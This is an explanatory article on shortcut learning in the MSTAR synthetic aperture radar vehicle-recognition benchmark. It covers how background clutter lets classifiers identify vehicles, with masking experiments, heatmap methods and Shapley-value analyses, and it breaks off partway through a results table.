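# Shortcut learning and background bias in military target recognition benchmarks

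## Radar images of vehicles and the MSTAR benchmark

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects, such as tanks or ships, in sensor data and identifies their type. Much of the research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes received along a flight path into a detailed image of the ground and works at night and through cloud. The usual test for ground vehicles is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of radar images that the US military collected in 1995 and 1996 and later released publicly. Neural networks now identify the correct vehicle in about 99% of its test images. It is less clear whether they do so by recognising the vehicles, because each image also shows the ground on which the vehicle stood, and the ground may reveal the vehicle's type.

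### How radar forms an image of a vehicle

An aircraft with a SAR system flies past a scene, sends radio pulses to one side and records the echoes. One dimension of the image is distance from the radar, which the system calculates from the delay between a pulse and its echo (Sandia National Laboratories, *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*).

Position along the flight path is harder to measure. An antenna of length L concentrates its beam into an angle of roughly λ/L, where λ is the wavelength, so at a distance R the beam is about Rλ/L wide, and objects closer together than that blur into one. The MSTAR radar worked in X-band, for which NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives wavelengths of 2.4 to 3.8 cm. At a wavelength of 3 cm and a distance of 5 km, telling apart two objects 0.3 m apart would take an antenna 500 m long, which no aircraft can carry. Instead, the aircraft flies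 that distance, called the "synthetic aperture", with a small antenna, and a computer combines the recorded echoes as though one long antenna had received them all.

The result looks a little like a black-and-white photograph from above, but its brightness shows how strongly each patch sent the pulse back towards the radar. A smooth metal plate acts as a mirror and looks dark unless it faces the radar. Where two surfaces meet at a right angle, the pulse bounces off one and then the other and returns the way it came. This "double bounce" can be strong enough to saturate the sensor, according to the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Introduction to SAR*. Military vehicles have many such corners, for example where a turret meets the deck, so a tank appears as a cluster of bright points with no clear outline. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points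 out that even a small change of viewing angle may alter which parts of a target reflect most strongly.

Two angles describe the radar's view of a target. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points to view the target. The azimuth angle, or aspect angle, is the direction from which the radar views the target, measured around it from 0 to 360 degrees.

The vehicle casts a shadow, a dark area behind it that the beam cannot reach. The shadow's outline carries information about the vehicle because it depends on the vehicle's height and profile. Capella Space, a radar satellite company, describes such a shadow as holding no information because no signal returns from it, but this is true only of the inside. On level ground, an object of height h has a shadow of length h/tan δ, where δ is the depression angle. A tank 2.2 m high has a shadow about 8.2 m long at 15 degrees,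 which is longer than its hull, and 2.2 m long at 45 degrees.

Everything else in the image is clutter, the radar return from the ground and vegetation around the target. Clutter looks grainy, an effect known as speckle. A patch of grass 0.3 m across contains many stalks and clods, all too small for the radar to separate, so the radar records the sum of their echoes. Because the echoes are waves, they may reinforce or cancel each other. If the radar's wavelength is 3 cm, moving one stalk 0.75 cm further away adds 1.5 cm to the round trip, which is half a wavelength and enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. Neighbouring patches of the same lawn therefore differ widely in brightness. NASA distinguishes speckle from random noise because speckle is the same in repeated images taken under identical conditions, and to that extent it is a property of the piece of ground.

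### From a scene to a label

A full SAR scene may cover a square kilometre or more, and a vehicle fills a tiny part of it. Zhou and colleagues describe a three-stage architecture that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. A fast prescreening step discards regions that obviously hold no target. A discrimination step then separates real targets from false alarms, and a classification step identifies each target's type. Most researchers now treat the first two steps as a single stage called "detection", followed by classification.

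The detection stage passes chips to the classifier, each a small image cut from the larger scene around one object. In *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)*, which describes test software built on MSTAR, Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross put the area of a chip at perhaps a few hundred square metres. The hull of a tank covers about 25 square metres, roughly a tenth of the chip or less. In the same paper, an ordinary prescreener run over 100 full scenes of background picked out 1,160 "target-like" chips of objects such as trees, rocks, fence corners and small buildings.

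Benchmarks for classifying vehicles by type mostly skip detection. Zhou and colleagues list twenty public SAR detection datasets, but most concern ships, and the three devoted to vehicles put every vehicle into a single class. Researchers normally use MSTAR as if detection had already succeeded. The classifier receives a chip with a vehicle at its centre and has to choose one label from a fixed list.

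The score is accuracy, the share of test chips that the model labels correctly. It means little unless compared with the chance level, the accuracy of random guessing, which is 10% for ten equally common classes.

### The MSTAR collection

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) ran the MSTAR programme. Wise and colleagues report two collections, in September 1995 near Huntsville, Alabama, and in November 1996 at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida. Both used an airborne X-band radar from Sandia National Laboratories with a resolution of one foot (0.3 m). At that resolution, a tank seven metres long spans about two dozen resolution cells.

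In *ATRNet-STAR*, which describes a newer and larger dataset, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) list the MSTAR scene as "grass" and the position of its targets as "ideally centered". They count three grasslands but add that most of the public images come from the same location. The column labels in Wise and colleagues' tables also indicate that, within each collection, all the images at depression angles of 15 and 17 degrees come from one scene.

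The public release covers all ten vehicle types only at 15 and 17 degrees. Some types also have images at 30 and 45 degrees, but most do not. Researchers therefore usually train on the 17-degree chips and test on the 15-degree chips. This is the standard operating condition (SOC), in which the test images come from nearly the same conditions as the training images. Tests that deliberately change one condition, such as the angle or the version of the vehicle, are called extended operating conditions (EOC). In the standard test, the same individual vehicles appear in both the training and test sets, and the radar beam is two degrees shallower in the test images.

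The counts below come from the tables of Wise and colleagues, added up by type.

| Type | Kind of vehicle | Individual vehicles | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | self-propelled howitzer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| BMP2 | infantry fighting vehicle | 3 | 698 | 587 |
| BRDM2 | armoured scout car | 1 | 298 | 274 |
| BTR60 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 256 | 195 |
| BTR70 | wheeled troop carrier | 1 | 233 | 196 |
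| D7 | bulldozer | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| T62 | tank | 1 | 299 | 273 |
| T72 | tank | 3 | 691 | 582 |
| ZIL131 | truck | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| ZSU23/4 | self-propelled anti-aircraft gun | 1 | 299 | 274 |
| Total | | 14 | 3,671 | 3,203 |

Papers on MSTAR often report other totals, usually because they include different BMP2 and T72 vehicles. The survey *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2021) lists two common ten-class versions. One uses all the serial numbers, which gives the totals in the table. The other keeps only the BMP2 numbered 9563 and the T72 numbered 132, so that every type has a single vehicle, which reduces the totals to 2,747 training and 2,425 test chips. A third version has only three classes (BMP2, BTR70 and T72), with 1,622 training and 1,365 test chips if all their serial numbers are used in both sets. Even the versions that use "all" the serial numbers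 leave out eight more T72s in the public release, in various configurations, which researchers keep for extended tests.

Totals for the whole dataset vary too. Wise and colleagues count 17,096 target chips over all angles, and Liu and colleagues give 14,557. The difference of 2,539 equals the number of chips showing SLICY, a metal test object made of simple shapes such as plates and cylinders. Most studies leave SLICY out.

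These choices affect how a score should be read. In the larger ten-class version, a program that always answered "BMP2" would be right on 587 of 3,203 chips, or 18.3%, well above the nominal chance level of 10%. In the smaller version, the best constant answer gets 11.3%. As the third column of the table shows, MSTAR contains only one physical vehicle for eight of the ten types, so a classifier that learned the peculiarities of its one T62 would do as well on the test as one that learned what T62s have in common.

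### Why there is so little other data

One reason is the work needed to collect the data. Someone has to fly a radar over vehicles of known type and position, from many directions and at several angles, and then process and label the results. Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years doing this for their own dataset.

Radar images are harder to label than photographs because an untrained person can't tell what object a cluster of bright points represents. Annotation therefore requires either specialists or a collection in which the organisers parked the vehicles themselves. Ships, unlike army vehicles, broadcast their identity to tracking systems, so researchers can label them by matching those records to satellite images. This probably helps explain why Liu and colleagues, when they gathered the public SAR datasets for earlier work, found fewer than 200,000 usable target images, mainly from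 ship datasets.

Access to the vehicles is another obstacle. Every type in the MSTAR table is a Soviet design except the D7, an American bulldozer. A military wants to recognise its adversaries' equipment, but it has to obtain a working example before it can image it by radar on a test range. This may also explain why so many types in MSTAR have only one vehicle, although this reason does not appear in any of the published accounts cited here.

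Secrecy also restricts access to data. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a collection that pairs real radar images with simulated ones. Only part of it is public, and the whole is available to employees of US government agencies and their contractors. Sandia National Laboratories has built a recogniser for 34 military ground vehicles and trained it entirely on images simulated from computer models. Its slides on the system note that the list of vehicles is "demonstration like" so that it can be unclassified, which suggests that the list in an operational system would be secret even if the images were not. Simulation avoids much of the cost, but simulated clutter and speckle differ from those in real images, and Zhou and colleagues warn that this gap often limits direct use of the simulated images.

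MSTAR dominates largely because it was free of these limits early on. AFRL still lists it on its public data site. A 2004 dataset from the British company QinetiQ was a more realistic test, with off-centre vehicles and stronger clutter, but it never became openly available. Two American sets of civilian vehicles, CV Domes and Gotcha, are open but come as raw radar echoes that the user must first turn into images. MSTAR chips are ready to use, and every new method can be compared with decades of earlier scores. By about the start of 2004, AFRL had compiled a list of 150 papers that used the data. In 2025, Liu and colleagues wrote that more than half of SAR ATR studies still rely on MSTAR. They were promoting a replacement, but their account of scores "near 99%" is hard to dispute, and scores that high are a reason to doubt that MSTAR can still separate a good method from a better one.

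### Shortcut learning

Suppose a pupil studies capital cities with an old pack of flash cards. The card for Portugal has a bent corner, and after a few weeks the pupil answers "Lisbon" on seeing the bend. The pupil always gets Portugal right with that pack but can't answer it with a new one.

The bent corner is a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the dataset but not in the conditions where the system will be used. Shortcut learning occurs when a model comes to depend on such cues during training. It can result from ordinary training, which adjusts a network until its labels are correct, regardless of which pixels it uses. A test set with the same bent corners cannot reveal the problem. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one reason SAR classifiers do worse under extended operating conditions may be that they rely on correlations that hold only within one dataset.

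People who worked with MSTAR had reason to worry about shortcuts early on. Each file has a header with details of the collection, and Wise and colleagues asked that systems under test not combine prior knowledge of the MSTAR collections with the site, time, latitude or longitude recorded there. That restriction does not cover the ground at the site, which is visible in the chip's pixels. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, a 2017 paper that introduced another radar dataset, reported that some methods had classified MSTAR images well even when the targets were hidden, and took this as a sign of bias in MSTAR.

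A score of 99% on the larger test set means about 32 mistakes in 3,203 chips. It is unclear how much of that score comes from the vehicle (its bright points and its shadow) and how much a network could have obtained from the rest of the image.

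## Recognising vehicles with the vehicle removed

Researchers can test how well the background predicts a vehicle's class by deleting the vehicle from every image and measuring how often a classifier still identifies it correctly. They have run this experiment on MSTAR since at least 2005, and their classifiers have scored well above chance.

### The background-only test

The experimenter chooses a region that should contain the vehicle, such as a square in the middle of the chip, and sets every pixel inside it to zero in both the training and test images. The experimenter then trains a new classifier on the masked training images, using the correct labels and the same procedure as for full images. The classifier's accuracy on the masked test images is the background-only accuracy.

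The background-only test needs the mask in the training images as well as the test images. A network trained only on full chips may fail on an image with a black square in place of the tank merely because the image is unfamiliar. Training on masked images lets the network get used to the square and learn from whatever is left. In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues masked images only at test time, to find out which regions an already trained network depended on.

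If the remaining pixels held no information about the vehicle, the classifier could only guess. Random guessing scores 10%, and always answering "BMP2" scores 18.3% on the larger version of MSTAR. The second figure is the stricter baseline, because a network can learn which label is most common without learning anything about the ground.

A high background-only score shows that the background holds information about the label, but not that a network trained in the normal way, on full chips, uses that information. Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022) concluded that their network, trained on MSTAR, classified only by the target. A high background-only score cannot refute this conclusion, because it comes from a different network, trained only on clutter.

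Low scores are also ambiguous because the background may hold little information, or the classifier may have failed to extract it. Background-only accuracy is therefore a lower limit on how informative the background is, and two classifiers can produce very different limits from the same pixels.

### The first experiments, in 2004 and 2005

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004), in *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR*, noted that most publications on MSTAR reported scores between 97% and 100%. They attributed these scores to the quality of the chips, which had centred vehicles, low noise and nearly exact scale, and examined how much the clutter and the shadow contributed. Their classifiers included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training example most similar to the test image and copies its label, and several support vector machines, which fit boundaries between whole classes.

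Accuracy fell on both MSTAR and the British QinetiQ data when the target was separated from its clutter and shadow. This suggests that part of the classifiers' accuracy had come from pixels outside the vehicle. It is unclear how much came from the clutter, because the shadow, which does carry information about the vehicle, was also removed.

Schumacher and Rosenbach interpreted the fall as a hint that classifying the real target requires strictly separating it from the clutter. They also recommended measuring the targets independently and, if possible, at different locations, so that the clutter in the test images would not correlate with the clutter in the training images. After comparing their classifiers, they concluded that the choice of classifier mattered less than data collection, image preparation and feature extraction.

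A year later Schumacher published a second paper on the subject, this time with Schiller. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) cite it as one of the papers in which pieces of clutter without any target gave better results than random guessing. Shaya (2026) summarises both Schumacher papers in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*. According to this summary, several recognition methods scored highly by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and the authors warned against extrapolating from MSTAR to real conditions.

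### Neural networks given only the ground

The warning seems to have had limited effect on practice. Thirteen years later, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN*, complained that neural networks with high scores on MSTAR still did not account for the correlation between training and test clutter. Most of those networks received only the central part of each chip, which removed much of the clutter but not all of it. The authors thought the published scores might therefore overstate how well the networks would perform in operation. They also trained a network on clutter alone, which, according to Shaya, reached over 40% accuracy on the ten classes.

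Shaya's own experiments use the larger ten-class version of MSTAR. The main network is ConvNeXt-Small, a modern image classifier already trained on ordinary photographs. Shaya set a central square of each 128 by 128 pixel chip to zero, then trained the network for 30 passes through the masked data from each of three random starting points. Shaya also ran the test on a small network with no previous training, using five sizes of square. The table gives the average scores and the size of the square on the ground, assuming MSTAR's pixels are 0.2 m apart.

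| Side of the masked square | Share of the chip still visible | ConvNeXt-Small | Small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 99.1% | 80.6% |
| 48 pixels (9.6 m) | 86% | – | 75.6% |
| 64 pixels (12.8 m) | 75% | 74.9% | 68.4% |
| 80 pixels (16.0 m) | 61% | – | 64.0% |
| 96 pixels (19.2 m) | 44% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| 112 pixels (22.4 m) | 23% | – | 39.9% |

Removing the central 96 by 96 pixels of the chip leaves only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, or about 3 m. From this frame, ConvNeXt still identified the absent vehicle in 73.3% of the test chips (about 2,350 of 3,203), four times the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. Accuracy was only 1.6 points lower than with a 64-pixel square removed, although the larger square removed a further 31% of the chip. Shaya concludes that the class information is spread through the clutter rather than confined to the area beside the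 vehicle.

The small network is a weaker classifier, and the comparison with its own full-chip score is striking. Removing the central 48 pixels cost it five points. If one looked only at the headline figure of 80.6%, there would be no way to tell that a network of the same design could come within five points of it from images with a hole where the vehicle had been. (A 48-pixel square covers a tank's hull but leaves much of its shadow in view, so not all of the 75.6% need come from the ground.)

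Shaya also ran the opposite test, keeping the central 64-pixel square and setting everything outside it to zero. ConvNeXt scored 98.5%. Both scores can be high because the centre of a chip can contain enough information to identify the vehicle while the area around the edge repeats most of it. A network trained on the full chip may use either region or both.

The 98.5% cannot be credited to the vehicle alone, however, because most of the "target-only" image is ground and shadow. The image is a square 12.8 m on a side, with an area of 164 square metres, and the hull of a tank covers about 25 of them. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, the survey of MSTAR methods, notes that researchers across the field crop or segment their chips to weaken the background correlation, but that the final patches differ in size from paper to paper and may still contain background.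 Cutting along the vehicle's outline gives a purer test. Shaya cites an experiment of this kind by Heiligers and Huizing, in which a neural network scored 97.2% on segmented targets. The vehicle alone therefore does seem to be enough for a high score on MSTAR, although a fairly high score is possible without it.

### How a patch of grass can identify a tank

The usual explanation is that each vehicle stood on its own patch of ground and the radar imaged it there for both the training and test sets, so the same patch appears under the vehicle's label in hundreds of training chips and again in the test chips. For the eight types that have only one vehicle, learning the patch would work as well as learning the type. The BMP2 and the T72 have three vehicles each, so a network would have to associate several patches with one label, which is not very difficult. Shaya points out that the collection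 details that might explain the correlation are not public, so this account is an inference from the scores and from how such collections normally work.

All the patches were flat grassland, but Li and colleagues note that grassland varies in the height, sparseness and water content of its vegetation, all of which affect how the ground scatters the radar's pulse. *SAR image classification based on CNN in real and simulation datasets*, a 2018 conference paper, also criticises MSTAR for the high similarity of the backgrounds within each class. This can happen without anyone planning it, because fourteen parking places in a field will differ a little, and a classifier can use those differences as a shortcut when each place is paired with one label.

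Speckle hides these differences from a person looking at the chips. An illustrative calculation shows why a computer can recover them.

Take a single-look image, meaning one made without averaging several images of the same scene. On perfectly uniform ground, the power returned by each resolution cell follows an exponential distribution. The natural logarithm of such a quantity has a standard deviation of π/√6, or about 1.28, and multiplying by 10/ln 10 converts this to decibels:

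σ = (10 / ln 10) × (π / √6) ≈ 5.6 dB

Because of speckle, two neighbouring cells of the same lawn often differ in brightness by a factor of three or more. If one vehicle stood on grass that reflects 0.5 dB (12%) more power than the grass under another, the difference would be undetectable in a single cell, since the speckle is eleven times as large.

A chip contains thousands of cells, however. With the central 64 pixels masked, about 490 square metres of ground remain, and at a resolution of 0.3 m this comes to a little over 5,000 cells. Averaging N independent values divides their standard deviation by √N, so for 5,000 cells the uncertainty in the average is

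5.6 / √5,000 ≈ 0.08 dB

The assumed difference of 0.5 dB is more than six times this standard deviation. A program that separated the two patches with a threshold halfway between their typical brightnesses would confuse them in fewer than one chip in a thousand. Even with the 96-pixel mask, about 3,200 cells remain and the uncertainty is 0.1 dB. A network needs no special design to take such averages, because many image classifiers, including ConvNeXt, end by averaging their filter responses over the whole image.

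The calculation assumes that the cells are independent, that each patch is uniform apart from speckle, and that its brightness stays the same from one chip to the next. It also assumes that the radar's calibration does not drift by several tenths of a decibel between images, and that the change from 17 to 15 degrees affects both patches equally. Real grass has tufts and hollows and does not meet all these assumptions, so the true uncertainty is larger than 0.08 dB. The figure of 0.5 dB is invented for the example. Even so, averaging over a chip reduces speckle about seventyfold, which can make differences far too faint to see usable.

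Average brightness cannot fully explain the results of Shaya's experiments. Shaya stretched the contrast of each chip separately so that its 1st and 99th percentiles fell on the same two values, which removes differences in overall brightness. The networks must have used something else, perhaps the texture of the ground, such as how clumped the bright cells are or how often very dark ones occur. The same averaging argument applies to these properties, because a network can measure each of them over thousands of cells. Li and colleagues give evidence that networks trained on full chips respond both to clutter texture and to the brightness of the target relative to the clutter.

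### Other explanations for the scores

The vehicle's shadow is the most obvious alternative. If it extends beyond the mask, a "background-only" chip still contains part of the vehicle's outline. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a tank 2.2 m high casts a shadow 8.2 m long. If the tank's highest part is at the centre of the chip, the 64-pixel mask covers only the first 6.4 m of the shadow and leaves nearly 2 m visible. The 96-pixel mask reaches 9.6 m and covers the whole shadow.

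If these shadow tips had supplied much of the information, the larger mask should have lowered scores substantially. ConvNeXt lost 1.6 points, and its scores varied between runs with standard deviations of 0.6 and 1.3 points. Leftover shadow therefore explains little of the score for vehicles of this height. It may matter more for taller ones. An object 3 m high casts a shadow 11.2 m long, which would extend past even the 96-pixel mask, and a network might learn to recognise a few tall vehicles by a dark notch on one side of the frame.

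The small network's accuracy fell by 14 points as the mask grew from 48 to 96 pixels, perhaps partly because the mask gradually covered the shadow. But the steepest fall, of 22 points, came between 96 and 112 pixels, when most of the shadows were already hidden and the visible ground shrank by almost half. This pattern is consistent with a network that relied on the ground. The 112-pixel mask reaches 11.2 m from the centre, just enough to cover the shadow of the 3 m object. With only a frame 8 pixels wide left visible, the small network still scored 39.9%, about twice what it would get by always choosing the most common class.

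A mask can also reveal the class through its shape. If an experimenter cuts each vehicle out along its outline, the hole is as long and wide as the vehicle, and a network could use it to tell a truck from a tank. Shaya avoided this by using a square of the same size for every chip. Since MSTAR's vehicles are at the centre, the square is also always in the same place, and a mask that is identical in every image can't help a network distinguish the classes.

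Image preparation can leak information about the vehicle in a less obvious way. Many programs rescale each chip so that its brightest pixel becomes white. That pixel usually belongs to the vehicle, so a very strong reflection from the vehicle makes the surrounding ground darker after rescaling. If the experimenter masks the vehicle only after this step, the brightness of the remaining ground still depends on the vehicle. Shaya prevented this leak by computing the contrast stretch from only the pixels left visible after masking.

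Belloni and colleagues raise the possibility that the clutter region contains multipath echoes, which are pulses that bounce between the vehicle and the ground before returning to the radar. These echoes arrive late, so the radar places them further away than the vehicle. They can carry information about the vehicle's height and structure, so a classifier that used them would still be recognising the vehicle. Multipath is a good candidate for explaining information close to the hull, but a poor one for the outer frame of the chip. An echo that appears 10 m behind the vehicle must have travelled 20 m further than a direct one, which would take several bounces around an object 7 m long, and each bounce would weaken the signal.

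Side lobes are harder to exclude. SAR image processing produces faint streaks from each very bright point along the two axes of the image, and these can extend well beyond the vehicle. They may appear in some of the area that Shaya's masks left visible. They would be strongest in narrow bands directly above, below and to either side of the vehicle, so training only on the four corners of each chip, which contain little except grass, would be a simple way to test how much they contribute.

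## Which parts of the image trained networks use

The background-only scores come from networks that trained on chips without vehicles. To find out which parts of the image a network trained on full chips uses, researchers test it with parts of the images hidden, or use attribution, which assigns each part of an image a share of the network's decision. Most of these studies found that MSTAR networks rely heavily on clutter, but one found no reliance.

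### Hiding regions at test time

Belloni and colleagues took AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on photographs, and retrained it on MSTAR until it identified 98% of the test chips. They then divided each test chip into vehicle, shadow and clutter using SARbake, a published set of outlines, and blacked out one or two of these regions without changing the network. The table gives the network's accuracy for each combination, over all ten classes and for four of them.

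| Regions left visible | All classes | T72 | BTR70 | ZSU23/4 | ZIL131 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% | 97% | 100% | 99% | 97% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 0% | 29% | 4% | 97% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% | 94% | 98% | 72% | 74% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 17% | 5% | 99% | 34% |
| Vehicle | 34% | 16% | 6% | 99% | 36% |
| Shadow | 16% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 48% |
| Clutter | 23% | 0% | 70% | 4% | 97% |

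Painting the clutter black cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, even though the whole vehicle and its shadow were still visible. Hiding the vehicle instead cut accuracy to 27%, so by this measure the network relied on the ground almost as much as on the vehicle.

The averages hide large differences between classes. The network identified the ZSU23/4 from the vehicle alone. It recognised the BTR70 in 70% of the chips that showed only clutter and in 6% of those that showed only the vehicle. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the correlation between training and test clutter may explain this. The network did poorly on the T72 when given only the vehicle or only the clutter, but scored 94% with both. Its 97% score on the ZIL131 without the vehicle could be the clearest example of a shortcut, but Belloni and colleagues also mention that the network may predict "ZIL131" whenever it is uncertain.

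These figures probably overstate how much the network relied on the clutter, because it had not trained on images with black areas. Networks trained on masked images do far better. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) obtained 97.2% on segmented targets, compared with 34% here, and, according to Shaya, 77.0% on the shadow alone, compared with 16% here.

The test with the hidden shadow gives a rough idea of how large this effect can be. A shadow is already nearly black, so painting it completely black keeps its outline, and may even sharpen it. This removes very little information, yet the network's score fell by 33 points. Some of that drop may come from lost information about the vehicle, because SARbake's outlines come from 3D models and do not always match the image, so the paint may have covered parts of the vehicle too. But it seems likely that the uniform patch itself confused the network.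 The clutter is a much larger region than the shadow, so hiding it may confuse the network more.

Belloni and colleagues propose filling the hidden regions with values that follow the distribution of real clutter. Geng and colleagues, whom Shaya cites, came close to this by replacing the clutter in the test chips with other clutter, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The fall was smaller than with black paint and is less likely to be caused by the fill, although a vehicle pasted onto new ground may have an unnatural edge.

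### Heatmaps

A heatmap colours each part of an image according to its influence on the network's decision. Belloni and colleagues made one kind of heatmap by masking small areas of the image. They rotated the chips so that all the vehicles faced the same way, slid a black square 11 pixels wide across them in steps of 5 pixels, and recorded the network's accuracy at each position. The most important parts were often turrets, cabins and the sides facing the radar. For the BRDM2 and the BTR70, however, hiding a piece of the surroundings lowered accuracy more than hiding a piece of the vehicle.

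Hiding a small square of the image can fail to reveal a region that the network uses. If two parts of the image are each enough to identify the vehicle, hiding either one leaves the score unchanged, and the map shows no important region. Belloni and colleagues give this as another possible explanation for why the ZIL131's map had no critical area.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) needs no masking. A convolutional network converts the image into a stack of feature maps, which are coarse grids that each record where some learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the network's score for one class and calculates how much that score would change if the value at each position in feature map Aₖ changed slightly. The average of these gradients over the grid is the weight wₖ of that feature map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of all the feature maps, with negative values set to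 zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ)

A program then enlarges the result to the size of the original image.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works without access to the network's internals. It makes many copies of an image, hides a different random set of patches in each, and records the network's score for every copy. It then fits a linear formula to the scores, and each patch's coefficient is its estimated influence.

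Heiligers and Huizing applied Grad-CAM to a network that scored 97.6% on MSTAR. According to Shaya, they found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. *Studying the Effects of Self-Attention on SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) reports that heatmaps for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fell on areas outside the vehicle or on only parts of it. When the researchers added attention modules, which adjust the weight of different features, the heatmaps covered the whole vehicle and only a little of the surroundings. The module whose heatmaps included the least of the surroundings improved accuracy by just 0.40 points, so the change would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone.

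Panati, Wagner and Brüggenwirth (2022), by contrast, concluded that their network used only information from the target and that "the clutter plays no role in it". They knew of the earlier work in which clutter alone had been enough to classify MSTAR chips. Their evidence was Grad-CAM heatmaps, supplemented by LIME and by SHAP, a method based on the Shapley values described below.

Grad-CAM heatmaps are blurred, which makes it harder to tell whether a network used the hull or the grass beside it. They usually come from the last convolutional layer, where the grid is coarsest. In ResNet-18, that layer reduces a chip 128 pixels wide to a 4 by 4 grid. Each cell spans 32 pixels, or about 6.4 m on the ground, nearly the length of a tank.

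*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of networks for diagnosing malaria, notes that Grad-CAM can also miss a region because of saturation. Gradients measure the effect of a small change. Once a network has ample evidence for a class, its score may level off, and a small change to any part of the evidence then has almost no effect. This could easily happen with MSTAR, where the vehicle and the ground often indicate the same label.

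When a heatmap highlights the background, it is also difficult to tell whether the map is wrong or the network relies on the background. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) compared six heatmap methods on a network trained to classify SAR targets. Grad-CAM's maps were too diffuse to outline the target, and in some images they centred on the background. The paper suggests that the peculiarities of SAR imaging are the likely cause, and recommends a new method whose maps fit the target closely. But the network may have been using the background in those images, in which case Grad-CAM was right. Researchers who choose a heatmap method by how well its maps cover the vehicle are likely to choose one that cannot reveal a shortcut.

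Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories object to this way of judging heatmaps for much the same reason in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* (2024). They applied nine attribution methods to six networks trained only on the simulated images in the SAMPLE dataset. The networks identified 87% to 94% of the real images, and the brightest parts of the heatmaps were mostly on or near the vehicle. This is consistent with the MSTAR findings, because the networks had no chance to memorise the real patches of grass.

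The study also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of method. It checked whether the maps were faithful, meaning that hiding the pixels a map rates as important changes the network's output. Only the two EfficientNet networks appeared to have faithful maps when the check used deconvolution, but all six networks did when it used feature ablation. The study also found that VGG16, a large network, relied more clearly on the vehicle than on its shadow, compared with the much smaller MNASNet. According to the study, however, several of its methods measure influence by comparison with a black image. Because a shadow is already almost black, these methods give it hardly any influence, however much the network uses it.

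Another way to check a heatmap is to train a new classifier on only the areas it highlights. *Explainability of Deep Networks for SAR Target Recognition via Class Activation Mapping* reports this test for three networks and three heatmap methods on MSTAR. The new classifiers scored between 70% and 81%, well below what networks achieve with full chips, so the highlighted areas left out much useful information.

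### Shapley values

Heatmaps show where influence is concentrated, but they do not directly give a region's total contribution. Shapley values measure that total. They come from cooperative game theory, where players earn a joint payoff and have to divide it fairly. Each player's share is the amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, averaged over every order in which the players could join. For an image, the players are its regions and the payoff is some measure of the network's performance.

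If N is the set of all n players and v(S) is the payoff when only the players in S take part, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the amount that i adds to S. The first is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the players in S come before i.

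Belloni and colleagues did not calculate Shapley values, but their results contain nearly all the data needed for an example. Three regions give eight combinations, and the table above gives the accuracy for seven. The eighth is a black image, which would look the same for every chip, so the network would always give the same answer and be right about 10% of the time. The regions can be added in six orders, and each row below shows how many percentage points of accuracy each region adds in that order.

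| Order | Vehicle | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, clutter | 24 | −1 | 65 |
| Vehicle, clutter, shadow | 24 | 33 | 31 |
| Shadow, vehicle, clutter | 17 | 6 | 65 |
| Shadow, clutter, vehicle | 71 | 6 | 11 |
| Clutter, vehicle, shadow | 42 | 33 | 13 |
| Clutter, shadow, vehicle | 71 | 4 | 13 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 41.5 | 13.5 | 33.0 |

In the first row, adding the vehicle raises accuracy from 10% to 34%, adding the shadow lowers it to 33%, and adding the clutter raises it to 98%. The three averages add up to 88 points, the difference in accuracy between the full image and the black one. Of those 88 points, the vehicle accounts for 47%, the shadow for 15% and the clutter for 38%.

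Clutter adds between 11 and 65 points, depending on what is already visible, because the regions interact. Starting from a black image, the vehicle alone adds 24 points and clutter alone adds 13, but together they add 55, which is 18 more than the sum. Clutter's 38% share therefore does not mean that the network would keep 62% of its performance without clutter.

The values also depend on the baseline, which is whatever fills a hidden region. The example above uses black, so it has all the problems of black paint. A different fill would change the seven accuracies and therefore the shares.

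### Clutter's share in eight networks

Li and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much clutter contributed to the output of eight networks trained on MSTAR. They divided the chips with the same SARbake outlines, but filled hidden regions with faint random noise so that they would not resemble shadows. They calculated the values from each network's raw score for the correct class, before its conversion into a probability. The table lists the networks in order of size and shows each region's share, averaged over five runs.

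| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter | Vehicle | Shadow | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 35.9% | 44.5% | 19.6% | 95.7% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27.1% | 53.2% | 19.7% | 97.2% |
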